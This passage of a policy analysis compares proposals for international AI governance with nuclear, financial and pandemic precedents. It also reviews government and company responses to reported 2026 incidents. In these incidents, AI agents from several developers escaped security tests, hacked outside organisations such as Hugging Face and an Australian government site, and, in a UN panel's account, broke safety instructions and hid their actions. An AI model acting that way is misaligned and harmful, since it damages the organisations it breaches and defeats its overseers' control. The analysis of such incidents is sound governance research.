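- For scientific assessment, the model is the UN's climate panel. Its reports appear only every six or seven years, which is far too slow for AI.
- For common standards, the models are the aviation and shipping agencies. But AI is not a single industry, so existing bodies should learn to deal with it in their own fields, as the World Health Organization (WHO) has begun to do.
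- For sharing the benefits, the choice is between health funds that help poor countries buy vaccines and the NPT's exchange of nuclear technology for restraint. They expect something in between.
- For collective security, the models are the IAEA, the export control groups, and bodies that warn of financial crises and epidemics.

Klein and Patrick expect few treaties at first. They think governments will begin with non-binding principles, form small coalitions where rivals cannot agree, and later formalise the results in international organisations. They expect no central direction, and they note that mechanisms for crisis response have often been set up after crises.

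So they divide the functions in advance but still predict something close to accretion. Governments can use their list to check what needs to be done, even without a founding conference to assign the tasks. They also want governments to agree on shared principles from the outset to prevent gaps and duplication, but no one in a regime complex has the authority to hold members to those principles.

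### A plan in stages

Belfield comes closest to a blueprint, with four institutions that support one another:

- National rules would apply to companies that train models with more than about 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Companies would first report such training runs, and later also have to assess the risks beforehand and pass independent tests before release.
- An International AI Agency would set common standards, monitor compliance and spread the benefits.
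- A Secure Chips Agreement would stop exports of the most advanced AI chips to countries that the agency had not found compliant.
- A partnership between the United States, its allies and companies would train the most advanced models itself.

Countries would join to get access to chips, which they cannot stockpile for long because each generation is soon out of date. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three firms, while each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between six and 59 manufacturers. Belfield thinks a registry of advanced chips could start with reports from six companies.

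He also answers the objection that governments disagree about the danger. National AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would publish evidence of what each new generation can do. These results would then persuade governments, as a shock might otherwise do. Nuclear history only modestly supports this hope. Officials already understood the risks of dual-use goods and of cross-border reactor accidents, but most governments accepted common rules only after something had gone wrong.

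Belfield is encouraged by the IAEA's slow growth. The agency's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and its model agreement for full-scope inspections came thirteen years after its founding. He expects AI institutions to grow in the same way, with each structure creating pressure to close loopholes and stop free-riding. This account is closer to Pierson's increasing returns than to rational design.

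But the nuclear suppliers closed the gap in their controls on dual-use goods only after Iraq had exploited it. Early steps can also be undone. Belfield counted President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI among the foundations already in place, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Wilkinson and colleagues write that the American government now prefers to shield the industry from regulation.

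Control over chip supply gives leverage only while no large seller stays outside the agreement, a limit the nuclear suppliers knew well. Belfield thinks the agency would probably begin with American allies and without China, so its rules would not bind the most likely alternative supplier. Klein and Patrick warn that strict conditions could drive developing countries towards China. In 1974, American officials similarly feared losing nuclear customers to other suppliers.

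Belfield names the bodies, their tasks and a sequence, but he calls the sequence "stylized" and says that policymakers need not commit to the agency or the chips agreement soon. He also admits that the scheme would lose much of its purpose if progress in AI stopped depending on ever more computing power.

### A platform under the United Nations

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), by contrast, puts coordination under the United Nations. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing, and Chinese and foreign experts contributed to the report, which predates the AI incidents of 2026. It proposes a platform, mandated by the General Assembly, that would coordinate the UN bodies already dealing with AI, set standards and have some oversight powers. Binding duties would come gradually, through conventions.

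The appendix is a checklist of 25 problems, each with a mechanism and a precedent. For the misuse of advanced models, the mechanism is a system of cross-border reports, and one precedent is the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents. For extreme emergencies, governments would jointly suspend dangerous research, halt the release of models and freeze funds, with WHO's emergency committee as a precedent. The entry on the 1986 convention describes its duty of urgent notification but leaves out Chernobyl, so it does not explain why governments accepted that duty.

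The authors expect agreement to come from shared values, common exposure to risk and the UN texts that governments have already adopted. They blame export controls and "small cliques" for the present mistrust, so the main incentive to join in Belfield's proposal is, in their account, one of the main obstacles to agreement.

| Task | Klein and Patrick | Belfield | World Internet Conference |
|---|---|---|---|
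| Assessing the science | A new standing panel, faster than the climate panel | National safety institutes and reports to AI summits | The UN's scientific panel on AI |
| Setting standards | Existing agencies, with stricter rules in small coalitions | International AI Agency | Existing standards bodies, coordinated through the UN |
| Checking compliance | Self-reports and peer review | International AI Agency, eventually inside data centres | Regular public reviews |
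| Controlling key inputs | Possible, but likely to provoke China | Secure Chips Agreement | International rules on computing power, data and chips |
| Sharing benefits | Funds and training, with some conditions | International AI Agency, and chips for compliant countries | Technology transfer and development funds |
| Responding to crises | A warning and response network | No separate body | Joint emergency measures |

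The three proposals largely agree on which tasks matter but differ on who should be in charge and what would make governments join. None of them needs every government to adopt the whole scheme at once, so the criticism that functional plans assume a single founding act mostly doesn't apply. A stronger criticism is that they cover what the bodies would do in far more detail than why reluctant governments would accept those bodies.

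### The case for preparing for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues begin with that reluctance. They think governments have understood the need for AI governance well enough but have failed for political reasons that better summits will not fix. They did desk research and interviewed crisis experts in 2025. They chose three past crises that differed in global impact, how much countries depended on one another, and the type of response.

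The financial crisis of 2007–08 is their example of strong intervention. Central banks and finance ministries rescued banks and restored lending. The G20 group of large economies became the main forum for coordination, and governments turned the existing Financial Stability Forum into the Financial Stability Board. New rules required banks to hold more capital, with extra requirements for the largest. Poorer countries had little say in these decisions.

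Their example of an informal network is the response to the WannaCry attack of May 2017. WannaCry locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and demanded payment. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Security companies and Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre shared information, and an independent researcher stopped the spread by registering a web address. Microsoft had published a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it.

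COVID-19 is their example of improvisation. WHO declared an emergency in January 2020, but it could not enforce a common response, and governments acted separately. Some hoarded vaccines, and the origin of the virus became a political dispute. Estimates of excess deaths range from 19 million to 36 million.

The five questions can be put to these crises as well, although the last row is a judgement.

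| Question | Financial crisis | WannaCry | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Earlier plan? | Partly; a forum and older bank rules existed | Yes; UN norms for state conduct online date from 2015 | Health regulations were in force |
| 2. Time to agreed text? | About seven months from the collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers to the new board | No new international text of its own | More than five years to the Pandemic Agreement |
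| 3. Who got the task? | An enlarged informal body and national regulators | National agencies | WHO |
| 4. What was left out? | A fair say for poorer countries | An international channel for response | Firm duties on sharing vaccines and on funding |
| 5. Needed the shock? | Probably | For Britain's reforms, probably; for the norms, no | Probably |

The answers to the third question look much like the nuclear ones, in that governments used existing institutions or built informal ones. The Financial Stability Board rests on a memorandum of understanding rather than a treaty, so it resembles the Nuclear Suppliers Group more than the IAEA. This supports the paper's finding that crises speed up the use of existing channels and seldom create new ones.

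The three cases give less support to Wilkinson and colleagues' larger argument, that a well-prepared response to an AI crisis could bring governance change that is rapid, binding and international. None of the cases had all three qualities. The financial reforms were quick and international, but the common standards became binding only through each country's own law. WannaCry mainly changed British practice. Wilkinson and colleagues present the pandemic as a warning, yet it is the only case that led to a new treaty, and that treaty was slow and weak on the most contested points. The best support for their argument is the pair of accident conventions that followed Chernobyl.

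### What three cases can prove

Wilkinson and colleagues explain the success of the financial response by four conditions:

- Harm fell on all the major economies at once.
- Capable institutions already existed.
- Experts agreed on what had gone wrong.
- A few authorities could act quickly.

They think WannaCry met enough of these conditions for a good response inside Britain, and COVID-19 did not. Earlier in the paper they give a different list, which is more about the response than the event: how leaders describe the crisis, who has legitimate authority, which channels are open and whether the main actors' interests align. The lists overlap, but governments can work on the second in advance, whereas they can't control whether an accident hurts every country equally.

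The paper rightly includes a failure, because a study of successes alone could not show that a condition made any difference. But three cases can cover at most three of the sixteen possible combinations of four conditions that are each present or absent. If finance had all four and the pandemic lacked most, one condition or several could explain the difference. The paper also includes no quiet periods for comparison, so it cannot show how often governments reach agreements without a crisis.

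Two of its lessons are in tension. The financial crisis suggests that broad shocks that hurt every major power offer the best prospects. WannaCry suggests that narrow technical crises are easier to handle, because experts can cooperate without their political leaders. Both can be true if narrow crises bring quick cooperation and broad ones bring new rules. WannaCry fits this reading, since it produced little international governance. The pandemic does not, because it was a broad shock that brought neither quick cooperation nor strong rules.

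### Predictions that events could refute

Wilkinson and colleagues published in March 2026, before the first AI incidents of that summer became public, so they could not have fitted their claims to them. They hedge most of their forecasts and set no deadlines. With a limit of two years after a crisis, which is generous for a window of attention, the forecasts can be put like this:

- Governments will respond mainly through existing bodies. A new organisation with its own treaty and staff within two years would count against this.
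- A crisis that hurts the United States and China about equally will lead to more international agreement than one that hurts mainly one of them, or that one can blame on the other.
- A failure in finance, cybersecurity or infrastructure, where technical experts have standing, will produce common rules sooner than a failure in a field without such experts.
- A crisis with a disputed cause will lead to national measures and few binding international ones.
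- Without a crisis, the United States and China will not accept binding limits on advanced AI. A treaty between them in a calm period would refute this.

The last prediction is the boldest. The Council of Europe's convention on AI does not refute it. The convention is a binding treaty that no disaster prompted, but it is about human rights and does not bind China.

Anyone who checks these predictions should record the conditions before looking at the outcome. Otherwise they may call the explanation of a crisis clear because governments acted on it, or contested because they did not. Whether the harm was equal is easier to judge in advance, although governments may disagree about that too.

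### Treaties drafted in advance

The paper's best-known advice is to have draft treaties ready before they are needed. Wilkinson and colleagues set three requirements for such a draft. Its core, including the main duties and the outline of enforcement, must be settled. The rest must come in separate parts that governments can match to the crisis. The draft should also rely as far as possible on existing enforcement mechanisms.

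Their example is the phase-down of hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerant gases that warm the climate, under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. An American-led draft was ready years before governments agreed on the Kigali Amendment in 2016. This shows that a draft prepared early can still be useful years later. But it is a poor example of crisis diplomacy, because they mention no shock in 2016 and credit political alignment for the agreement.

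The first requirement is also harder to meet than it looks, because settling the main duties would require governments to agree in substance on the subject that the paper describes as deadlocked. The paper proposes separating consensus from formal commitment. Governments could signal support for a text without giving up much, and put off enforcement, burden-sharing and limits on sovereignty until they bring it into force.

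Nuclear negotiators often got stuck on such hard questions. A dispute over armed forces held up the nuclear terrorism convention for years, even after the attacks of 2001. A draft that postpones the hardest questions may therefore save weeks on the easy articles without shortening the main delay.

Other parts of the advice need no treaty. The Financial Stability Board could extend its crisis arrangements to failures caused by AI. Governments could give AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies, set up hotlines, and practice identifying the cause of an incident together. Companies could build shutdown mechanisms into their systems. These measures are easier to start than a new treaty and fit the finding about existing channels better.

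### For and against waiting

The paper does not recommend waiting. It describes its approach as second-best to governments agreeing before a crisis. But a government could read the paper as permission to postpone decisions, so the arguments for and against delay need weighing.

One objection is that rules written after a crisis come late and fit the last accident. The nuclear cases support this. Warnings had failed at Chernobyl, and governments quickly agreed on rules for them afterward, but they took eight years to adopt a treaty on prevention. Rules written after a crisis also come too late to prevent its damage. Wilkinson and colleagues estimate that the financial crisis wiped out more than $2 trillion in asset value and that WannaCry cost around $8 billion.

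Advocates of preparing for a crisis would reply that late rules are better than none, and that preparation can make them broader and quicker. The first point is convincing when a problem recurs in a similar form, as bank failures do, but less so for AI, where the next accident may involve very different systems from the last.

A more serious objection is that the first AI disaster might be too large to learn from. Governments can learn from a shock only if they survive it in good order and get another chance. Even Smetana and O'Mahoney think stress helps a regime only up to a point. The Chatham House paper's own list of possible crises includes engineered pathogens that overwhelm health systems and the loss of human control over AI systems.

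An AI failure that froze financial markets would probably meet most of their conditions for a crisis to lead to good rules, since it would hurt all the major economies, and regulators with recognised authority already exist. An epidemic that began with AI-designed pathogens would look more like COVID-19, with a disputed origin and a weak international body in charge. If one country's autonomous weapons started a war, others would blame that country. On this theory, some of the worst disasters are among the least likely to lead to good rules, which is a strong reason not to rely on disasters to produce them.

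The strength of the objection depends on how likely such a disaster is and on whether planning would reduce the risk. Let *L* be the loss from an overwhelming first disaster and *p* the chance that the first serious disaster is of that kind. Let *a* be the chance that governments adopt a plan beforehand, *e* the share of the risk that the plan then removes, and *C* the cost of planning. On this ground alone, planning is worthwhile if

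*a* × *e* × *p* × *L* > *C*

Suppose that *a* is 5%, *e* is 20% and *p* is 2%. Planning is then worthwhile if the possible loss is more than 5,000 times the cost of planning, so a possible loss of more than $50 billion would justify a $10 million effort. These figures are invented, but they show that a plan can be worth writing even if governments will probably ignore it. If *a* is zero, as the strictest sceptics believe, this argument fails.

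Governments do sometimes prepare for a catastrophe that has not happened. Klein and Patrick point to planetary defence, the search for asteroids that could hit the Earth. According to the US government, astronomers have found 95% of the roughly 1,000 nearby objects larger than a kilometre across, and none is on course to hit the planet. They have found only 42% of the 25,000 or so that are larger than 140 metres, any of which could destroy a city. The United States has led international work on warning and planning. But nobody owns or profits from asteroids, and they give no country an advantage over its rivals, so cooperation is much easier than it would be for AI.

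Sceptics of planning reply that plans produce only documents when political will is missing, and there is plenty of evidence for this. Governments have adopted many statements of principle on AI, and Klein and Patrick observe that most use the same adjectives, such as "ethical" and "trustworthy", while national laws diverge. The World Internet Conference cites a UN count covering seven major AI governance initiatives. Only seven of the 193 member states took part in all of them, and 118 took part in none.

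Yet some documents that have little effect at first become useful later. The IAEA's voluntary guidelines became the basis of the two accident conventions after Chernobyl changed governments' minds. This is the strongest argument for drafting AI rules now, because it does not require governments to want the rules yet. It also suggests that the sceptics and the planners disagree less than they seem to. A plan that fails today may be the text governments negotiate from after a crisis, if it covers that kind of crisis.

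The conventions kept the guidelines' vague test for which accidents to report. If a draft for AI is also vague about which events to report, negotiators in a hurry will probably leave it that way. Ortega, cited in Hatz's review, recommends that AI developers decide in advance which events count as reportable.

Drafts also reflect the interests of whoever writes them. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that countries left out of the talks after 2008 had rules imposed on them, and they want governments to help poorer countries prepare. The nuclear suppliers likewise wrote their guidelines without including the buyers.

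## What states built for AI before and after the incidents of 2026

Governments built several AI institutions before any AI system had caused a well-known accident. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into another company, an event that looks more like the nuclear shocks. This allows a comparison of what governments built before and after the disclosure, though less than five months have passed since then.

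### Institutions that came before the incidents

Most of these institutions took shape after November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT.

| Institution | When | What prompted it | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Britain 2023, South Korea 2024, France 2025, India 2026 | ChatGPT and researchers' warnings | Non-binding statements |
| National AI safety institutes | From November 2023 | The first summit | Government offices that test advanced models |
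| Network of institutes | Agreed May 2024, first met that November | The second summit | Informal group |
| EU duty to report serious incidents | Agreed 2023, in force August 2025 | A law proposed in 2021, extended after ChatGPT | Binding law |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | August 2025 | An advisory body's report of 2024 | Expert panel and regular meetings |

Whether governments built these measures without a shock depends on whether the release of ChatGPT counts as one. The release was sudden and widely noticed, and it exposed gaps in the rules, but like India's 1974 nuclear test, it demonstrated a capability rather than causing a disaster. If it was a shock, most of the measures in the table were responses to it, but if only harmful events count, governments adopted all of them in advance.

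The EU's AI Act shows how hard it is to separate crisis from deliberate design. When the European Commission proposed it in April 2021, the rules depended mainly on what a system was for, such as sorting job applications, but a model like the one behind ChatGPT has no single purpose. Governments had started to add general-purpose models to the draft before ChatGPT came out, but negotiators did not settle the strictest duties, for models that pose a "systemic risk", until December 2023. Developers of those models must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. ChatGPT probably made these duties stricter, but the Commission had proposed the law more than a year before its release.

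The summits and the institutes owe more to ChatGPT. Britain announced the first summit in June 2023 and held it that November at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a statement on the risks of advanced AI. Britain and the United States announced their institutes at the same time. Nine countries and the EU later formed the network. Support then weakened without any event to explain it. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's statement in February 2025, and by that summer both had dropped "safety" from their institutes' names.

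The UN bodies are the clearest case of deliberate design. UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed an advisory body in October 2023. A year later, its final report recommended a panel to assess the science and a separate forum for governments to discuss policy. The advisers did not recommend an international AI agency, although they thought governments might need one if the risks became more serious. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025, according to its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026). The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity and write only about non-military AI. Their annual reports inform the forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and the UN does not review or approve their findings.

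Governments did divide functions between purpose-built bodies before a disaster, which the strictest sceptics of planning say they will not do. But they chose the functions that constrained them least, and neither UN body can inspect a company or impose binding rules on a government.

US and Chinese officials first met about AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, before the Hugging Face incident became public, the two governments agreed to new AI safety talks, as Chow reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). The United States wanted a protocol of best practices to keep criminals and other private groups from exploiting the most powerful models, according to Lawder's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, thought China was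 interested because the United States was ahead in AI.

### The incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a security test and broken into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the following weeks Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their own models had hacked outside organisations during tests, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, then revealed that an OpenAI agent had entered a government health-statistics site in June.

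### What companies had to report

Legislators wrote the reporting rules before any of this happened, so the incidents are a test of drafting in advance. The results were mixed.

The EU's AI Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI disclosed it to the AI Office, as Herbosch explains in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026). He warns that future incidents may fall outside this duty. One weakness is the Act's definition, which covers incidents that lead to certain harms, such as death, serious damage to property or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. An agent that breaks into a company and does little damage may not qualify, even if it could easily have done more.

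The incident was reportable in the EU but not in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. California officials said it fell below the threshold in the state's reporting law, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research institute GovAI. Under that law, a loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone.

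The rules were less effective at exposing incidents. GovAI points out that the public learned of the incidents from independent researchers, government testers, the AI companies and the breached companies. Google disclosed that its model had hacked three companies in May only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to disclose the 18 June incident in Australia.

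GovAI also finds few requirements to learn from companies' reports. EU law does not require independent investigations or require developers to routinely share lessons with one another. OpenAI's case led to voluntary investigations with useful findings, but their limited scope left important questions unanswered.

GovAI has seven recommendations for closing these gaps:

- Companies should report near misses as well as actual harm.
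- The duty should cover incidents during training, testing and internal use.
- Independent investigators should examine the most serious cases.
- It should be easier to trace an agent's actions to its developer.
- Developers should have to preserve specified data.
- Regulators should try out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.
- Developers should have to plan repairs, and someone should check that they carry them out and that others learn from them.

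The first of these resembles the failed 1986 proposal to make governments report nuclear emergencies that stayed within their own borders. The case for it is stronger for AI, since a break-in during a test may be the only warning before a worse one. But regulators who receive reports of every near miss need a way to rank them, and companies will be reluctant to hand over evidence that others could use against them in court. Legal protection would reduce that reluctance but make companies somewhat less accountable.

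### Four responses between September and November

On 21 September, the UN panel published its first thematic brief, an assessment of the Hugging Face incident. It found that three conditions for a loss of control had come together in a real system: a harmful goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The panel concluded that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security.

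The AI panel published its brief about two months after the disclosure, a small fraction of the time the UN's climate panel takes to produce a full report. It could move quickly because its members were already in place and could choose a subject without asking governments for a new mandate. This speed is an advantage of building a body early, although the brief is not binding.

On the same day, OpenAI called for the United States to lead an international coalition on AI standards, Ruberry reported in *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (2026). The proposal resembles a supplier group, since the leading developers are mostly American. OpenAI's own agents had caused the best-known incident, and the company would gain if foreign rivals had to meet the same standards. American officials had a similar commercial reason for wanting common nuclear export rules in 1974.

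On 25 September, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a US-China dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. China published a matching statement the next day, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The White House used President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese government kept to "AI". The two countries had already held a first dialogue that month as part of their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

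Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit produced no formal AI agreement and that American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met. Such preparation is normal for a summit, but it means the leaders' talks did not create the plans. The same visit brought a promise to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between the two armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

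Guterres made the broadest request. He called on governments to spend no more than a year developing a framework for managing AI risks, open to all countries, because people need international oversight to keep control of the technology (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 24 November 2026).

None of the four responses created a new international organisation with its own treaty and staff.

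### The November meeting

The US and Chinese governments had promised to hold another round of their dialogue in November. IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) interpreted this as the leaders' next meeting, at a summit of Asian and Pacific economies in Shenzhen. The US Treasury secretary also expected that meeting to advance the dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He hoped the two governments would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command.

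Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026). Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for joint work on safety and for AI to remain under human control, as EconoTimes reported in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two governments still disagreed over AI chips and export controls, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

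BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement to establish basic safeguards but gave no details, while Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described contrasting approaches. Without a published text, the report is weak evidence of an agreement. It is also unclear whether officials held a separate session of the AI dialogue in November. Two days before the leaders met, neither government had announced a date for one.

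### How the incident channel is meant to work

Through the channel, Washington would promptly warn Beijing if an American model caused a serious incident, and Beijing would do the same for Chinese models. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government had explained by 17 November who would staff the channel, which incidents would call for a warning, or what the other side should do on receiving one.

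Christopher LaRoche, cited in EconoTimes, argued that without shared criteria a government could mistake a technical failure for an attack. If an American agent broke into a Chinese power company during a test, it would look to Chinese officials much like an American cyberattack. A warning would help only if it came before they decided how to respond and they believed it.

Even a well-staffed channel would depend on someone telling the government about an incident first. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, considers this the main limit of copying nuclear arrangements, because private companies do the most advanced AI research. The United States regulates those companies lightly and relies on them to report incidents voluntarily. If Google's May hacks had reached a Chinese company, Washington might have had nothing to send through the channel until reporters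 started asking questions.

The channel also connects only two countries. OpenAI's agent entered an Australian government site in June, but Australia would have received no warning through the channel. The 1986 accident convention, by contrast, requires a government to notify every state that may be affected.

### Comparison with the 1963 hotline

Journalists compared the channel with the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up after the Cuban missile crisis. During the October 1962 crisis, messages between President Kennedy and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took hours to send, decode and translate. Khrushchev had his final offer read out on Moscow radio partly to save time.

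The United States and the Soviet Union had each proposed better communication between leaders before the Cuban missile crisis, in draft treaties on general disarmament presented in April and July 1962 respectively. Both drafts were too broad to have any chance of adoption. In December the United States proposed a direct communications link as a separate measure, and the two governments signed a memorandum on 20 June 1963, less than eight months after the crisis ended. The link was working by the end of August. It carried written messages by teleprinter, and leaders first used it in earnest during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967.

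The hotline is therefore another case where a shock helped governments adopt something they had already proposed. It also shows the value of a small proposal that negotiators can separate from a larger one.

Al-Sayed prefers to compare the channel with the nuclear risk reduction centres that the two countries agreed to set up in 1987. These centres transmit notifications under arms control agreements around the clock.

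| | Hotline, 1963 | Risk reduction centres, 1987 | AI incident channel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Messages between leaders in a crisis | Notices required by agreements | Warnings of serious AI incidents |
| When to send a message | Leaders decide | Agreements specify | Not announced |
| Who knows the facts first | Mostly governments | Governments | Mostly companies |
| Staffing | Continuous | Continuous | Not announced |
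| What the governments published | A memorandum with a technical annex | A formal agreement | A sentence in each side's summary |

The 1963 memorandum did not specify when to use the hotline either, but it hardly needed to, because heads of government could judge for themselves. The AI channel needs written criteria much more, because it is meant for events that may look minor at first, and an official on night duty who receives a company's report cannot make that judgment.

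Al-Sayed sees one benefit in starting before the details are settled. Agreeing on short, standard messages would force both governments to think about technical and organisational questions, which might lead to wider rules. The nuclear record gives this some support, since technical work on the accident guidelines later became treaty text. But she also thinks such a channel is pointless without state regulation of the companies, and the Trump administration has been moving away from such regulation. In September it criticised AI developers for "doomerism" and "globalist governance" proposals.

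### Answers to the five questions

The times below run from OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026.

| Response | 1. Earlier plan? | 2. How long? | 3. Who got the task? | 4. What was left out? | 5. Needed the shock? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel's brief | Yes, a panel created in 2025 | About 2 months | The existing panel | Power to investigate or set rules | The brief yes, the panel no |
| OpenAI's coalition | Similar ideas from researchers | About 2 months to the call; no agreed text | Nobody yet | Still only a proposal | Unclear |
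| US-China dialogue | Yes, agreed in May 2026 | About 2 months to the first round | Existing trade talks | Any binding limit | Probably not |
| US-China incident channel | The idea, but no known draft | About 2 months to agreement in principle | The two governments | Threshold, staffing, companies' duty to report | Perhaps |
| Guterres's framework | Partly, in the 2024 report | About 4 months to the call; no agreed text | Nobody yet | Still only a request | Unclear |

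The two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue before the incidents, so the incidents can at most have brought the meeting forward or changed its agenda. There is some sign that they changed the agenda. In May the Americans spoke mainly of stopping private groups from misusing powerful models. By November Bessent was speaking of serious incidents involving each country's own models and of testing before release. This change would be expected if the summer's events had shown officials a different danger, but officials may have broadened the agenda anyway as the talks became more serious.

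The channel fits Kingdon's policy window more closely. Researchers had been recommending hotlines, a problem became visible, and two governments that wanted a good summit took up a solution that was easy to adopt. However, there is no sign that either government had rejected a channel before July, so the evidence that the incidents were necessary for the channel is weaker than the evidence that Chernobyl was necessary for the accident conventions.

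### The Chatham House forecasts so far

Wilkinson and colleagues named four conditions that helped governments to respond well to the financial crisis. Only one or two held, and those only in part, in the summer of 2026:

- Harm did not fall on all the major economies at once. The known victims were a few companies and public websites.
- Some capable institutions existed, such as the EU's AI Office, but the United States had no comparable regulator.
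- Experts agreed on what had happened more than on why. Industry critics blamed lax security, while the UN panel also blamed the way developers train agents.
- A few governments could have acted quickly, but the most important one did not want new rules.

Under these conditions, the theory predicts a weak international response, mostly through existing channels, and that is what happened. The first US-China round took place inside trade talks, and the UN panel already existed. This is only weak support for the theory, though, because a forecast that governments will do little would be correct after most events.

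The more distinctive forecasts remain unresolved. Technical failures in a field with established experts should produce common rules sooner than other failures. Cybersecurity is such a field, but governments have not agreed on any common rules. There is also no comparison case to show whether a crisis that hurt the United States and China equally would have led to more. The two countries have not accepted binding limits on advanced AI either. Wilkinson and colleagues expect this in the absence of a crisis, so it would count against their forecast only if the incidents were a crisis in their sense, and the incidents did not meet most of their conditions for one.

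Companies have changed their conduct more than governments have. OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models, a voluntary step it can reverse at any time, and delayed the release of one of them. Anthropic called for slowing AI progress, and the heads of other AI companies endorsed the idea, according to Al-Sayed. After Chernobyl, by contrast, governments acted first. They agreed on the accident conventions within months, while nuclear plant operators took three years to found an association that could check on its members.

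### What less than five months can show

The responses to the nuclear crises looked unimpressive at the same stage. Between four and five months after India's test, American officials were only starting to send other suppliers a list of aims. At the same point after Iraq admitted to enriching uranium, the IAEA's Board had not decided anything. After the attacks of 2001, the Security Council had ordered all states to act against terrorism, but the IAEA's nuclear security plan was still waiting for approval. Chernobyl was the exception, as negotiators had already agreed on new nuclear rules, and they had earlier guidelines to work from.

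A rough calculation shows how little the present lack of common rules for AI should change anyone's mind. Suppose that in July someone thought it equally likely that the incidents would or would not lead to such rules in the end. All four nuclear shocks did lead to some, but only one had done so by this stage. If rules are coming, the chance of seeing none yet is therefore about three in four, and if they are not coming, it is one. The probability that they are coming falls from 50% to

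0.75 / (0.75 + 1) ≈ 43%

The figure of three in four comes from only four cases, which people remember because rules followed. A longer wait would be more informative, because each of the four nuclear shocks led to at least one agreed text within two years. If governments still have no common rules for AI by July 2028, it will be much harder to argue that they are merely slow.
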